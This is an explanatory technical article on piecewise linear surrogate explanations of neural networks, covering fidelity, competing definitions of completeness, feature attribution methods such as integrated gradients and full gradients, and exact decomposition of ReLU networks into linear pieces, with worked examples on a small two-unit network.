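# Piecewise linear surrogate explanations of black-box models and the completeness requirement

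## Black boxes, surrogate models and piecewise linear functions

A surrogate explanation is a simple model used to explain a complicated one. The complicated model, often a neural network, makes useful predictions, but nobody can follow how it reaches them. An analyst therefore fits a second model, with a formula short enough to read, to the original's outputs and studies that instead. Linear formulas are a common choice because they are easy to read, but a single one is often too crude. One remedy is a piecewise linear surrogate, which uses several linear formulas, each valid in its own part of the input space.

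### Black boxes and the models that replace them

A black box is a model whose outputs a person can obtain but whose workings they cannot follow. Sometimes this is because a company sells predictions and keeps the model secret. With neural networks, the cause is more often size, and people could not follow the workings even if all the weights were published. A network passes its input through layers of small computing units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear function. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, one prediction can take millions of multiplications, and people have no chance of following the exact route from input to output.

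Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, without changing it. The alternative is to train only models simple enough to understand directly, which may reduce accuracy. Many post-hoc methods need only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, so the same method works on a neural network, a large collection of decision trees or any other model. However, the explanation is separate from the model and may not match its behavior.

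Surrogates are post-hoc explanations of this kind. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes how to build one, using car insurance pricing as its example. The insurer first trains a black box on its data, then records the black box's predictions for every row of another dataset. Finally, it trains a readable model on that dataset to reproduce those predictions rather than the drivers' actual outcomes. If the black box overestimates the risk of some group, a good surrogate will overestimate it too, as an explanation of the black box should.

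Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the black box's. It differs from accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with the truth. A fidelity figure means little without knowing which inputs the analyst used to compare the two models and how the analyst measured agreement. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 means perfect agreement. Another is the largest gap between the two models' outputs on the chosen inputs. A surrogate can have a high R² despite a large maximum gap, because a few large errors have little effect on an average.

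Surrogates also differ in the inputs they cover. A local surrogate imitates the black box near one input, usually to explain a single prediction. LIME, a widely used method, fits a local linear model. A global surrogate imitates the black box over the whole input domain. Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) write in *GLEAMS* that local methods need a fresh computation for every new example, while global explanations are often either too simple to be reliable or too complex to use. They propose a piecewise linear surrogate intended to provide both local and global explanations.

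### How people read a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The weights show how each feature affects the prediction. Molnar's *Interpretation* illustrates this with houses. One more unit of size changes the estimate by the weight for size, and adding a garden changes it by the weight for having a garden. If a model predicts a price of 50,000 plus 2,000 per square metre plus 15,000 for a garden, then for two houses of the same size, the predicted price is 15,000 higher for the one with a garden.

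This is convenient because the 15,000 holds for every house, large or small. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) call the coefficients of linear regression the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect. The weights and the constant fully specify the model.

Neural networks rarely behave like this. An extra year of age might raise a predicted medical risk steeply at seventy and hardly at all at thirty, and the size of the rise might also depend on blood pressure. For non-linear models, Scholbeck and colleagues argue against averaging the effect over all patients and reporting a single number. They propose dividing the feature space into parts and reporting an average effect within each. A piecewise linear surrogate goes further and gives a complete linear formula for each part.

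### Piecewise linear functions and a small network

Income tax is a familiar piecewise linear function. Within a tax band each extra pound of income adds a fixed amount of tax, and the amount changes at the edge of the band. The general definition in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) allows any number of inputs. A continuous function is piecewise linear if there is a finite list of formulas, each a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, such that at every point the function equals at least one formula on the list. A linear region, or piece, is a connected part of the input space on which one formula holds. (Because of the constants, "piecewise affine" would be the correct term, but hardly anyone in this literature uses it.)

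Many neural networks are piecewise linear because of the non-linear step inside their units. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit that computes ReLU(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, therefore has two pieces. On one side of the boundary w·x + b = 0 the unit is on and outputs w·x + b, and on the other it is off and outputs zero. Adding piecewise linear functions or feeding one into another always gives another piecewise linear function. A ReLU network only combines its units in these ways, so it is piecewise linear however many layers it has.

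A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to take apart by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)

f = 2·h1 - h2 + 0.5

The unit h1 is on when x1 + x2 is greater than 1, and h2 is on when x1 is greater than x2. This gives four combinations of on and off. For each combination, we replace a unit that is on with the expression inside its brackets and a unit that is off with zero, then collect terms. When both units are on, for example, f = 2(x1 + x2 - 1) - (x1 - x2) + 0.5, which simplifies to x1 + 3·x2 - 1.5.

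| Units on | Where | f equals | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | x1 + 3·x2 - 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 only | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | -x1 + x2 + 0.5 | -1 | 1 |
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off, and it determines which formula applies. At the input (1, 0.5) both units are on, so the first row applies and gives 1 + 1.5 - 1.5 = 1. Running the network directly gives the same answer, because h1 and h2 are both 0.5 and f = 1 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The formulas agree where their pieces meet, so all four give 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), where the two boundaries cross.

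Now suppose that both inputs range from 0 to 1 and that an analyst fits a single linear formula. The two boundaries are the diagonals of this square, so each piece covers a quarter of it. The formula with the smallest average squared error is 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 - 0.33. Its R² is about 0.68, and its largest error, at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), is about 0.83, on a function whose values range only from -0.5 to 2.5. The weights are perhaps a worse problem than the errors. The formula gives x1 a weight of 0.5, which is the average of its weights in the four pieces (1, 2, -1 and 0) but is correct in none of them. Where only h2 is on, even the sign is wrong, because raising x1 lowers the output.

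A local surrogate avoids this error but can be wrong outside the region where it was fitted. If the analyst fits a linear model close to the input (0.5, 0.2), where only h2 is on, the result is -x1 + x2 + 0.5, which matches the network exactly there. At (1, 1), the same formula gives 0.5 and the network gives 2.5. The formula doesn't show where it is valid. The table of four pieces avoids both problems because it matches the network everywhere and includes the region where each formula applies.

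### The case for piecewise linear surrogates

Advocates of these surrogates point out that each piece can be read like a linear model. In Visani and colleagues' surrogate, the user finds the box-shaped cell that contains the example and reads off that cell's weights. The edges of the cell also show how much of the input space the explanation covers, which LIME does not report. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) applies similar reasoning to local explanations. It replaces LIME's linear model with MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), a regression method that lets the slope change at selected values of a feature, and claims that this raises fidelity with about the same interpretability. That seems plausible if the slope changes only a few times, but less so if it changes dozens of times.

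With enough pieces, a piecewise linear function can also come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves a version of this by construction. For inputs between 0 and 1, the proof divides each axis into M equal steps and cuts each resulting cube into simplices (triangles for two inputs, tetrahedra for three). On each simplex, it uses the one linear formula that matches the target function at the corners. A continuous function cannot change much across a very small simplex, so the error shrinks as M grows. If the function's steepness is bounded, doubling M halves the guaranteed error. The domain has to be bounded because, on an unbounded one, the gap between a finite number of straight pieces and a curve such as x² grows without limit.

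ReLU networks can be explained exactly, without approximation. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove that a classifier built from such units is mathematically equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each responsible for one convex region with flat sides. The usual practice is to train a simpler model to mimic the network, but they argue that the mimic never fully matches the network's behaviour. They also see an advantage in giving all inputs in the same region the same explanation, since other methods can give very different explanations for two inputs that look identical.

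Dong, Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim for piecewise linear functions in *How to Explain Neural Networks* (2021), calling them close to a perfect explainable model. They argue that an explanation should be complete, meaning faithful to the model over its entire domain, and that the effect of each of the explanation's parameters should be known. In their view, piecewise linear functions meet both requirements. *Interpretability as Approximation* (2024), a later version of the same work, makes the weaker claim that such models are well suited to the task because they are easy to understand and approximate efficiently.

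Whether a piecewise linear function is easy to understand depends on how many pieces it has. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that every ReLU network is a piecewise linear function and that every piecewise linear function can be represented exactly by some ReLU network. Piecewise linear surrogates therefore include every ReLU network that people find unreadable. Chu and colleagues themselves remark that these networks are usually considered black boxes, although they are widely known to be piecewise linear.

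The number of linear regions rises quickly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows two networks with random weights and only two inputs each. One has 20 hidden units and 114 linear regions, and the other has 25 hidden units and 110 regions. A full table like the one above would need more than a hundred rows for either network, and most networks of practical interest have far more than two inputs.

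Approximation can also require many pieces. For a smooth curve in one input that is not a straight line, the error of any approximation with p pieces always exceeds some constant divided by p², according to the same textbook. For example, joining points on the curve x² between 0 and 1 with straight segments of equal width leaves a largest error of 0.25 with one segment, 0.0625 with two and 0.0025 with ten. The grid construction needs far more pieces as the number of inputs grows. Ten steps along each axis make 200 triangles for two inputs and 12 million simplices for five. Better placement of the pieces can be much more efficient than a uniform grid, but greater accuracy on a curved function still requires more pieces.

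Readers need a simple surrogate. *Methods Overview* would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as a linear regression with very few features or a very short decision tree, and doubts whether even those deserve it. Visani and colleagues say their surrogate is convenient to look at when the partition has "not too many cells". However, their algorithm keeps splitting a cell until the linear fit inside it has an R² above 0.95 or the cell holds too few sample points to continue, and neither rule depends on how many cells a person can read.

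## What it means for an explanation to be complete

"Complete" has several meanings in research on explaining models. Dong and colleagues use it to mean that an explanation agrees with the black box over the whole input domain. In work on feature scores, it usually means that the scores for one prediction add up to a set total. A method can meet either requirement without meeting the other, and the two give users different information.

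### Agreement on every input

Dong and colleagues turn their two requirements into definitions, which are the same in both versions of their work. The first concerns the surrogate alone. A model is explainable if people can know the global impact of each of its parameters on the output, a property they call explicitness. The second compares the surrogate with the black box. An explainable model E interprets a black box f if, for a chosen error δ,

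|f(x) - E(x)| < δ for every input x in the domain.

This limits the largest error, so a small average error isn't enough. The single linear formula fitted to the two-unit example network counts as an interpretation only if δ is larger than the formula's largest error, about 0.83, while the table of four pieces counts as one for every δ.

The analyst has to choose both δ and the domain. An error of 0.05 is negligible in a house price but large in a predicted probability of 0.02. If the domain is every possible 784-pixel greyscale image, nearly all of it looks like noise, and the definition treats noise the same as photographs. An analyst would probably prefer to cover only realistic images, but that set has no simple description.

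### Classifiers and their decision boundaries

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. For classifiers, Dong and colleagues replace the error limit with the simpler condition that the surrogate must return the same label as the black box on every input. They then argue that meeting the error limit guarantees matching labels when δ is small enough.

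Their proof looks at one input. Let f_i be the black box's top score there and f_j any other score. The surrogate's margin between the same two classes is

E_i - E_j = (f_i - f_j) + (E_i - f_i) + (f_j - E_j).

The first bracket is positive, and each of the others is smaller than δ in absolute value. As δ shrinks, the surrogate's margin approaches the black box's and eventually becomes positive, so the labels agree.

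This is correct for that input, but the required δ depends on the input. The two errors can together reduce the gap between the black box's top two scores by almost 2δ, so agreement is guaranteed only where that gap exceeds 2δ. If the scores change continuously, the gap shrinks to zero at the boundary between two classes. Any fixed δ is therefore too large to guarantee agreement close enough to the boundary, though the surrogate may still agree there if it is more accurate than guaranteed. A single δ is enough for a finite list of inputs without ties, because it can be set below half the smallest gap.

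The number of inputs at risk depends on how fast the gap widens away from the boundary. In the example network, f is 0.5 throughout the flat piece, which covers a quarter of the square. Suppose a bank approves applicants when f exceeds 0.55, and a surrogate computes f + 0.06 everywhere. This surrogate meets the definition with δ = 0.07, about 2% of the function's range, but it approves every applicant in the flat piece, all of whom the network would reject. Where f is steep, the same error would move the boundary only slightly.

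Equal labels don't guarantee close scores. Two classifiers can agree on every label even if one gives the predicted class a probability of 51% and the other 99%. A surrogate that matches only the labels cannot explain the black box's confidence.

Dong and colleagues also prove that interpreting a classifier is equivalent to knowing its decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label switches. The boundary cuts the domain into regions with one label each, and a list of those regions gives the label of every input. Conversely, a surrogate that gives every input the same label as the classifier has the same regions, and the boundary is where they meet. The argument needs the added condition that we also know which class lies on each side of the boundary, because swapping two classes leaves the boundary unchanged.

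The theorem covers only agreement, since the proof does not use explicitness. For 784-pixel images, the classifier's decision boundary is typically a 783-dimensional surface. It determines every label, but nobody can look at it and see why the classifier treats two images differently.

Completeness is also hard to check. Tests on sample inputs can refute it but cannot confirm it, because the definitions also cover untested inputs. If the surrogate and the black box are both ReLU networks, a verification program can compare them on all inputs. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two such networks stay within a given error of each other is coNP-complete. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove the same for deciding whether two networks always return the same label. A single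 counterexample is enough to answer either question in the negative, and it is easy to check once found. But unless P equals NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the networks.

Verification programs still settle many individual cases. Teuber and colleagues get large speedups when the two networks have similar weights, for example when an engineer makes one by deleting connections from the other. A surrogate trained from scratch would rarely meet this condition. Teuber and colleagues also propose a different equivalence property, based on the classifier's confidence, which their program can verify over larger parts of the input space. This seems sensible because small errors in the scores matter most where the top two classes are nearly tied.

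### Explicitness and the "lazy explainable model"

Explicitness is an informal idea. Dong and colleagues give no test for whether someone knows a parameter's impact, and they don't specify who has to know it or how much work it may take. They do say that a derivative is not enough to show a parameter's global influence. They class linear and piecewise linear models as white boxes, and deep networks, kernel methods and ensembles (models that combine many smaller ones) as black boxes.

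The example network shows what they may have in mind. In the table of pieces, raising the weight of x1 by 0.1 in one row raises the output by 0.1·x1 on that piece and changes nothing elsewhere. If an engineer instead raises the weight from x1 into the hidden unit h1 by 0.1, the output rises by 0.2·x1 wherever h1 was already on, but the line where h1 switches on also moves, which changes the shape of all four pieces. A reader can still follow this with two hidden units, but in a deep network the change would also shift the boundaries of the many later units that h1 feeds.

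The table and the network are still the same function, so explicitness depends on a function's written form, while completeness depends only on its values. This creates a problem for the definitions, because a ReLU network is both a deep network and a piecewise linear function. If it counts as a piecewise linear model, it is its own interpretation. Setting E = f gives zero error everywhere, which satisfies the definition without explaining anything.

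Dong and colleagues call such a network a "lazy explainable model", one whose pieces are not listed in advance but can each be computed when needed. The analyst supplies an input, records its activation pattern and computes the linear formula for that piece, using the exact method of Chu and colleagues. A full list could require checking up to k^n patterns, where n is the number of hidden units and k is the number of linear segments in each unit's activation function. For ReLU units k is 2, so 30 hidden units give more than a billion possible patterns, although many may match no input.

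The lazy version works well for individual questions. A rejected loan applicant can get the exact formula for their own piece. But an auditor who wants to know whether a higher income ever counts against an applicant would have to examine every piece that an applicant could fall into, and requesting pieces one at a time doesn't show whether any are left.

Dong and colleagues concede much of this in the 2024 article's discussion of limitations, where they write that the number of dimensions makes it impossible to extract all the pieces and so to provide a complete explanation. They propose training a ReLU network to imitate other kinds of black box, but they call the network's error "uncontrollable". Their definition requires a bound on that error at every input, but their method for general black boxes doesn't supply one.

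*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) treats completeness and interpretability as separate goals that are hard to achieve together. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. It is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand, in terms that mean something to them. A list of every operation and parameter in a neural network would be perfectly complete but too long for a person to understand. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify a single image.

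Gilpin and colleagues treat completeness as a matter of degree, while Dong and colleagues' definition is pass or fail once the analyst has chosen δ. A surrogate with ten pieces that is accurate in most situations but badly wrong in a few would fail that definition, though people might still find it useful. Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging an explanation method along the whole curve from the most interpretable explanations to the most complete, because a single point gives little information. They also consider it fundamentally unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. By that standard, anyone who cuts a surrogate down to a few pieces should report where it departs from the black box and by how much.

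### Scores that add up

Dong and colleagues cite two papers on feature attribution when they introduce completeness, but both papers use the word differently. A feature attribution method gives each input feature a score for one prediction. In the more common usage, the method is complete if those scores add up to the output, or to the change in output from a reference input.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) wanted an alternative to the gradient, the list of the output's local slopes with respect to each feature. They illustrate the gradient's weakness with the one-input network f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

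Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x', an input chosen to represent the absence of the features. For images they suggest a completely black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages each feature's slope along the way:

score of feature i = (x_i - x'_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i on the line from x' to x).

In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the scores sum to f(x) - f(x'), even for ReLU networks, whose slopes jump at the boundaries between pieces.

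Sundararajan and colleagues call this kind of completeness a sanity check that the method is fairly comprehensive in its accounting. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as with an insurance premium. They also prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

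In the two-unit example network, the output is 1 at the input (1, 0.5) and 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0), so the scores have to sum to 0.5. On the line from the baseline to the input, only h2 is on for the first two-thirds, and both units are on for the last third. The slope for x1 is therefore -1 and then 1, which averages -1/3 over the line. The slope for x2 is 1 and then 3, which averages 5/3. Multiplying these averages by the changes in x1 and x2, which are 1 and 0.5, gives scores of -1/3 for x1 and 5/6 for x2, which sum to 0.5.

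However, the score for x1 is negative even though its local slope at (1, 0.5) is 1, so a small increase in x1 would raise the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving the size and sign of the scores their meaning. This is correct in the sense that each score is a share of the output's change from the baseline. A user would be wrong to conclude from the negative score that lowering x1 would raise the output.

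The scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), where the output is also 0.5. The line to (1, 0.5) stays within a single piece and x2 never changes, so x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0. The score for x1 has changed sign, although the network, the input and the total are the same. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero. That would exclude both baselines here, but other networks can have several inputs with outputs near zero.

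### Accounting for the constants

Dong and colleagues instead criticize gradient-based explanations for ignoring biases, the constants inside a network's units. In the example network, the local slopes at (1, 0.5) are 1 and 3. Multiplying each slope by its input and adding the products gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, but the output is 1. The missing -1.5 is the constant in that piece's linear formula.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, trace this constant back to individual units. They prove that the output of any ReLU network equals the sum of each input times the output's slope with respect to that input, plus the sum of each bias times the output's slope with respect to that bias. They call both sets of terms together full gradients. In the example, h1 has a bias of -1, and the output rises by 2 for each unit added to that bias, so the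 bias contributes -2. The unit h2 has no bias, and the constant at the end of the network contributes 0.5. These contributions add up to the missing -1.5.

| Method at (1, 0.5) | x1 | x2 | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope times input | 1 | 1.5 | left out | 2.5 |
| Full gradients, multiplied out | 1 | 1.5 | -1.5 | 1 (the output) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | -1/3 | 5/6 | none | 0.5 (the change) |
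| Integrated gradients from (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.5 (the change) |

Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more loosely than Sundararajan and colleagues. The scores need not add up to a particular value, as long as a fixed rule can recover the output from the scores and the input. Srinivas and Fleuret also want the scores to stay the same throughout a linear piece, since the model's formula is the same there. They call this weak dependence on the input.

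They prove that a method with only one score per feature cannot in general have both properties on piecewise linear functions. A linear formula with D inputs has D weights and a constant, which makes D + 1 numbers, and D scores have no room for the last one. (Strictly, the proof needs the scores to vary continuously with the formula, because a contrived rule could pack two numbers into one.)

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but violates weak dependence. In the example network, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) lie in the same piece, yet with (0, 0) as the baseline, x1 scores 2/3 at (2, 1) and -1/3 at (1, 0.5). In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, integrated gradients even ranks the two features in opposite orders for two inputs in the same piece.

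Full gradients have both properties because they include a term for every bias. A linear formula also has both, and it is shorter because it merges the bias terms into a single constant. Dong and colleagues use the full-gradient identity to write the formula for each piece. Full gradients at one input describe the piece around that input, while a surrogate that is complete over the domain needs a formula for every piece. Srinivas and Fleuret face a version of the readability problem even with one piece. To show their result as a picture, they combine the terms into one heat map, which they acknowledge can no longer have both properties.

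### Questions that complete attributions leave open

Users of feature scores often want to know how the model would behave if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) shows that complete scores can be useless for this. Its theorem applies to methods that are complete in the adding-up sense and also linear, which means, roughly, that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, meet both conditions. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide. For some questions about the model's behaviour, the scores are then no more useful than random guessing.

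A complete explanation can give the same score to two models that respond differently to a change in the input. Suppose each model has a single input x. Model A computes f(x) = x. Model B rises by 4 per unit up to x = 0.5 and then falls by 2 per unit. Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so a complete method has to give x a score of 1 in both cases. Yet raising x slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. A deterministic rule that predicts the direction of this change from the score alone has to give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. Answering at random doesn't help, because any increase in the chance of being right about one model is an equal decrease for the other.

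Linearity extends the problem to several features. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on how much its function changes between the baseline and the input. The function's shape near the input can then vary almost arbitrarily without affecting the score.

This is a worst-case result over a class of models, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead for every trained network. A network that is almost linear between the baseline and the input would cause little trouble. Bilodeau and colleagues also find that the plain gradient succeeds on questions about very small changes, even though its scores don't sum to the change in the model's output. For other questions, they favour stating exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers a different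 kind of completeness, that of feature rankings. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear (strongly correlated).

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) call the completeness axiom "overly restrictive" when combined with sensitivity, which they define as the rule that a feature with no effect on the model gets a score of zero. Together, the two axioms fully determine the scores for any model that uses only one feature. They prove that if a method also satisfies linearity, each score it gives for a smooth model is the local slope times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the scores also vary in a controlled way with the model, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model, so all these methods give the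 same scores.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks between pieces. This makes the limit much less informative, because the curvature at a kink grows as the smoothing gets finer. The remainder is large in the example network at (1, 0.5), where slope times change gives scores of 1 and 1.5 and integrated gradients gives -1/3 and 5/6.

With a surrogate that is exact over the whole domain, a user can answer the question about models A and B that they could not answer from the scores. The weight is 1 for A and, beyond x = 0.5, -2 for B. A small δ alone does not guarantee correct weights, since a surrogate can stay very close to a function while zigzagging around it with the wrong slopes. The user also has to read the weights directly, because condensing them into one set of additive scores makes models A and B indistinguishable again.

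## Splitting a ReLU network exactly into its linear pieces

Anyone who has a ReLU network's weights can compute the exact linear formula that applies to a given input and the exact region where that formula holds. Chu and colleagues based their explanation method, OpenBox, on this calculation, which needs only matrix multiplication.

### From an activation pattern to a formula

A hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b and applies ReLU to each result. ReLU keeps the value of a unit that is on and replaces the value of a unit that is off with 0. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, therefore write the ReLU step as multiplication by a diagonal matrix D, which has a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else.

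To find the formula for an input x, we run the network once on x and record which units are on. This gives a matrix D for each hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the output is

f(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves one set of weights and one constant:

weights = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1

constant = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3

Deeper networks only add more factors of the same kind. Inputs with the same activation pattern share the same D1 and D2, so the formula is exact for all of them. Chu and colleagues also allow other piecewise linear activation functions. For these, the slope of the segment in use replaces the 1 or 0, and the segment's constant is added to the biases.

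The two-unit example network has one hidden layer. The rows of W1 are (1, 1) and (1, -1), b1 is (-1, 0), the output weights W2 are (2, -1) and the final constant b2 is 0.5. At the input (0.5, 0.2), the hidden units h1 and h2 have values of -0.3 and 0.3 before ReLU. Only h2 is on, so the diagonal of D1 is (0, 1). Then W2·D1 = (0, -1), which removes h1 from the calculation, and multiplying by W1 gives the weights (-1, 1). The hidden units' biases contribute nothing to the constant, so it is 0.5. The resulting formula, -x1 + x2 + 0.5, matches the table of four pieces and gives the network's output of 0.2 at this input.

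Classifiers usually apply softmax to turn their scores into probabilities. Softmax is not piecewise linear, so the linear formulas give only the scores. But softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the boundary between any two classes is still flat within each piece.

### The region where the formula holds

The formula is valid until some unit switches on or off. A unit in the first layer is on when w·x + b > 0, which is a linear inequality in the inputs. The value of a unit in a later layer depends on the earlier units, but once we fix which of those are on, the same matrix calculation gives its value as a linear formula in x. Each hidden unit therefore contributes one linear inequality, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of them.

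Chu and colleagues use this to prove that every region is a convex polytope, meaning a shape with flat sides that contains the line segment between any two of its points. If two points satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does every point between them. Some regions extend to infinity, which a stricter definition of a polytope would not allow. In the example, the inequalities at (0.5, 0.2) are x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2. Within the square where both inputs range from 0 to 1, they describe the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

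A unit in a second layer can have a boundary that bends. Suppose we add a third unit, g = ReLU(f), which switches where f = 0. Where only h2 is on, this boundary is the line x1 - x2 = 0.5, and where both h1 and h2 are on, it is the line x1 + 3·x2 = 1.5. The two lines meet at (0.75, 0.25), on the boundary where h1 switches on. In the other two pieces f is at least 0.5, so the new unit is always on. The three units therefore produce six of the eight possible activation patterns.

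### How OpenBox collects pieces

OpenBox runs the network on each training example in turn and records the activation pattern. If the pattern is new, OpenBox computes the linear classifier and the inequalities for that piece and stores both. When a later input falls in a piece that has not been stored, the analyst can compute that piece and add it.

The split takes little computation. In an image classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, recording a pattern takes about 6,300 multiplications and computing a new piece takes 15,700. With the hidden layers fixed, the total grows in proportion to the number of training examples and the number of input features. It is highest when every example has its own pattern.

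The explanation of a prediction has two parts. The decision features are the weights for each class in the piece's linear classifier, which show how each input feature affects that class's score. The boundary features are the weights in the inequalities, which show why the input belongs to this piece rather than a neighbouring one. OpenBox drops inequalities that the others already guarantee.

Chu and colleagues tested the method on three small classification tasks. One used 20,000 synthetic points in a plane. The other two used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, with 8,000 training images per task. For each of the three tasks, they trained an ordinary network and one with restrictions on its weights.

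| Task | Hidden units | Possible patterns | Patterns found, ordinary network | Patterns found, restricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 22 | 2^22 (about 4.2 million) | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots or bags | 10 | 2^10 (1,024) | 78 | 3 |
| Coats or pullovers | 10 | 2^10 (1,024) | 23 | 18 |

They attribute the low counts to dependence between layers, the effect that removed two of the eight patterns in the example above. This cannot fully explain the low counts for the image networks. The first layer has eight units, and unless one unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', all 256 on/off patterns of those units occur somewhere in the 784-dimensional input space. Some of these patterns may require pixel values that no image can have, but the counts of 78 and 23 are low at least partly because pictures of clothing occupy only a small part of the space.

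On 600 test images from each image task, OpenBox's linear classifiers gave exactly the same predictions as the network. The two are the same function, so this result mainly confirms that the program works. LIME's local models came close to the network's predictions on boots and bags but were far off on coats and pullovers, and some of their predicted probabilities were outside the range from 0 to 1.

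Chu and colleagues also compared each image's decision features with those of its nearest neighbour. The features were identical for about half of the images, because those images shared a linear piece with their neighbour. LIME's explanations for neighbours were less alike. The results for the other half show a limit on how consistent any exact method can be, because an accurate explanation has to change when the network applies different linear weights to two similar images.

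In another test, they set the highest-weighted pixels in each image to zero and measured how much the restricted network's prediction changed. On both tasks, zeroing the pixels OpenBox chose changed the prediction more than zeroing those LIME chose. This is better evidence that the weights are useful, since it measures how the pixels they pick out affect the network's prediction, not just whether the weights agree with the network.

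### Accurate pieces with cluttered features

An exact explanation can be hard to read even when the network has only ten hidden units, as in the coat and pullover task. Logistic regression, a single linear classifier, got 83.9% of the test images right, and its weights formed a clear picture highlighting the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. The ordinary network got 86.8% right, but Chu and colleagues describe its decision features as cluttered and possibly hard to understand.

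The restricted networks addressed this because their training did not allow negative weights and pushed many weights to zero. The decision features then highlighted recognisable parts of the clothes, and test accuracy hardly changed, at 86.7% for coats and pullovers and 99.9% for boots and bags. There is no such comparison for the synthetic points. The improvement requires retraining the model, so it doesn't help an analyst who has to explain a network already in use.

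The restricted coat network is also close to being a linear model. One of its 18 pieces contains 98% of the training images and classifies 89.4% of them correctly. That piece's linear formula would classify about 88% of all the training images correctly even if it failed on every image outside the piece. Logistic regression's accuracy was 84.7%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network sets aside a few awkward images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest. This may have helped training find a good formula, but the finished network gets little of its accuracy from the other 17 pieces.

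### Inspecting and merging the pieces

Sudjianto and colleagues wrote a software package, Aletheia, that collects pieces in the same way and adds tools for studying them. One tool plots each piece as a line whose height at each feature shows that feature's weight. If a feature has a positive weight in every piece, raising it always raises the output. If the sign of its weight differs between pieces, the feature has a non-linear effect or interacts with others. The plot would help the auditor in the earlier loan example, but it leaves out any piece that contains no training examples.

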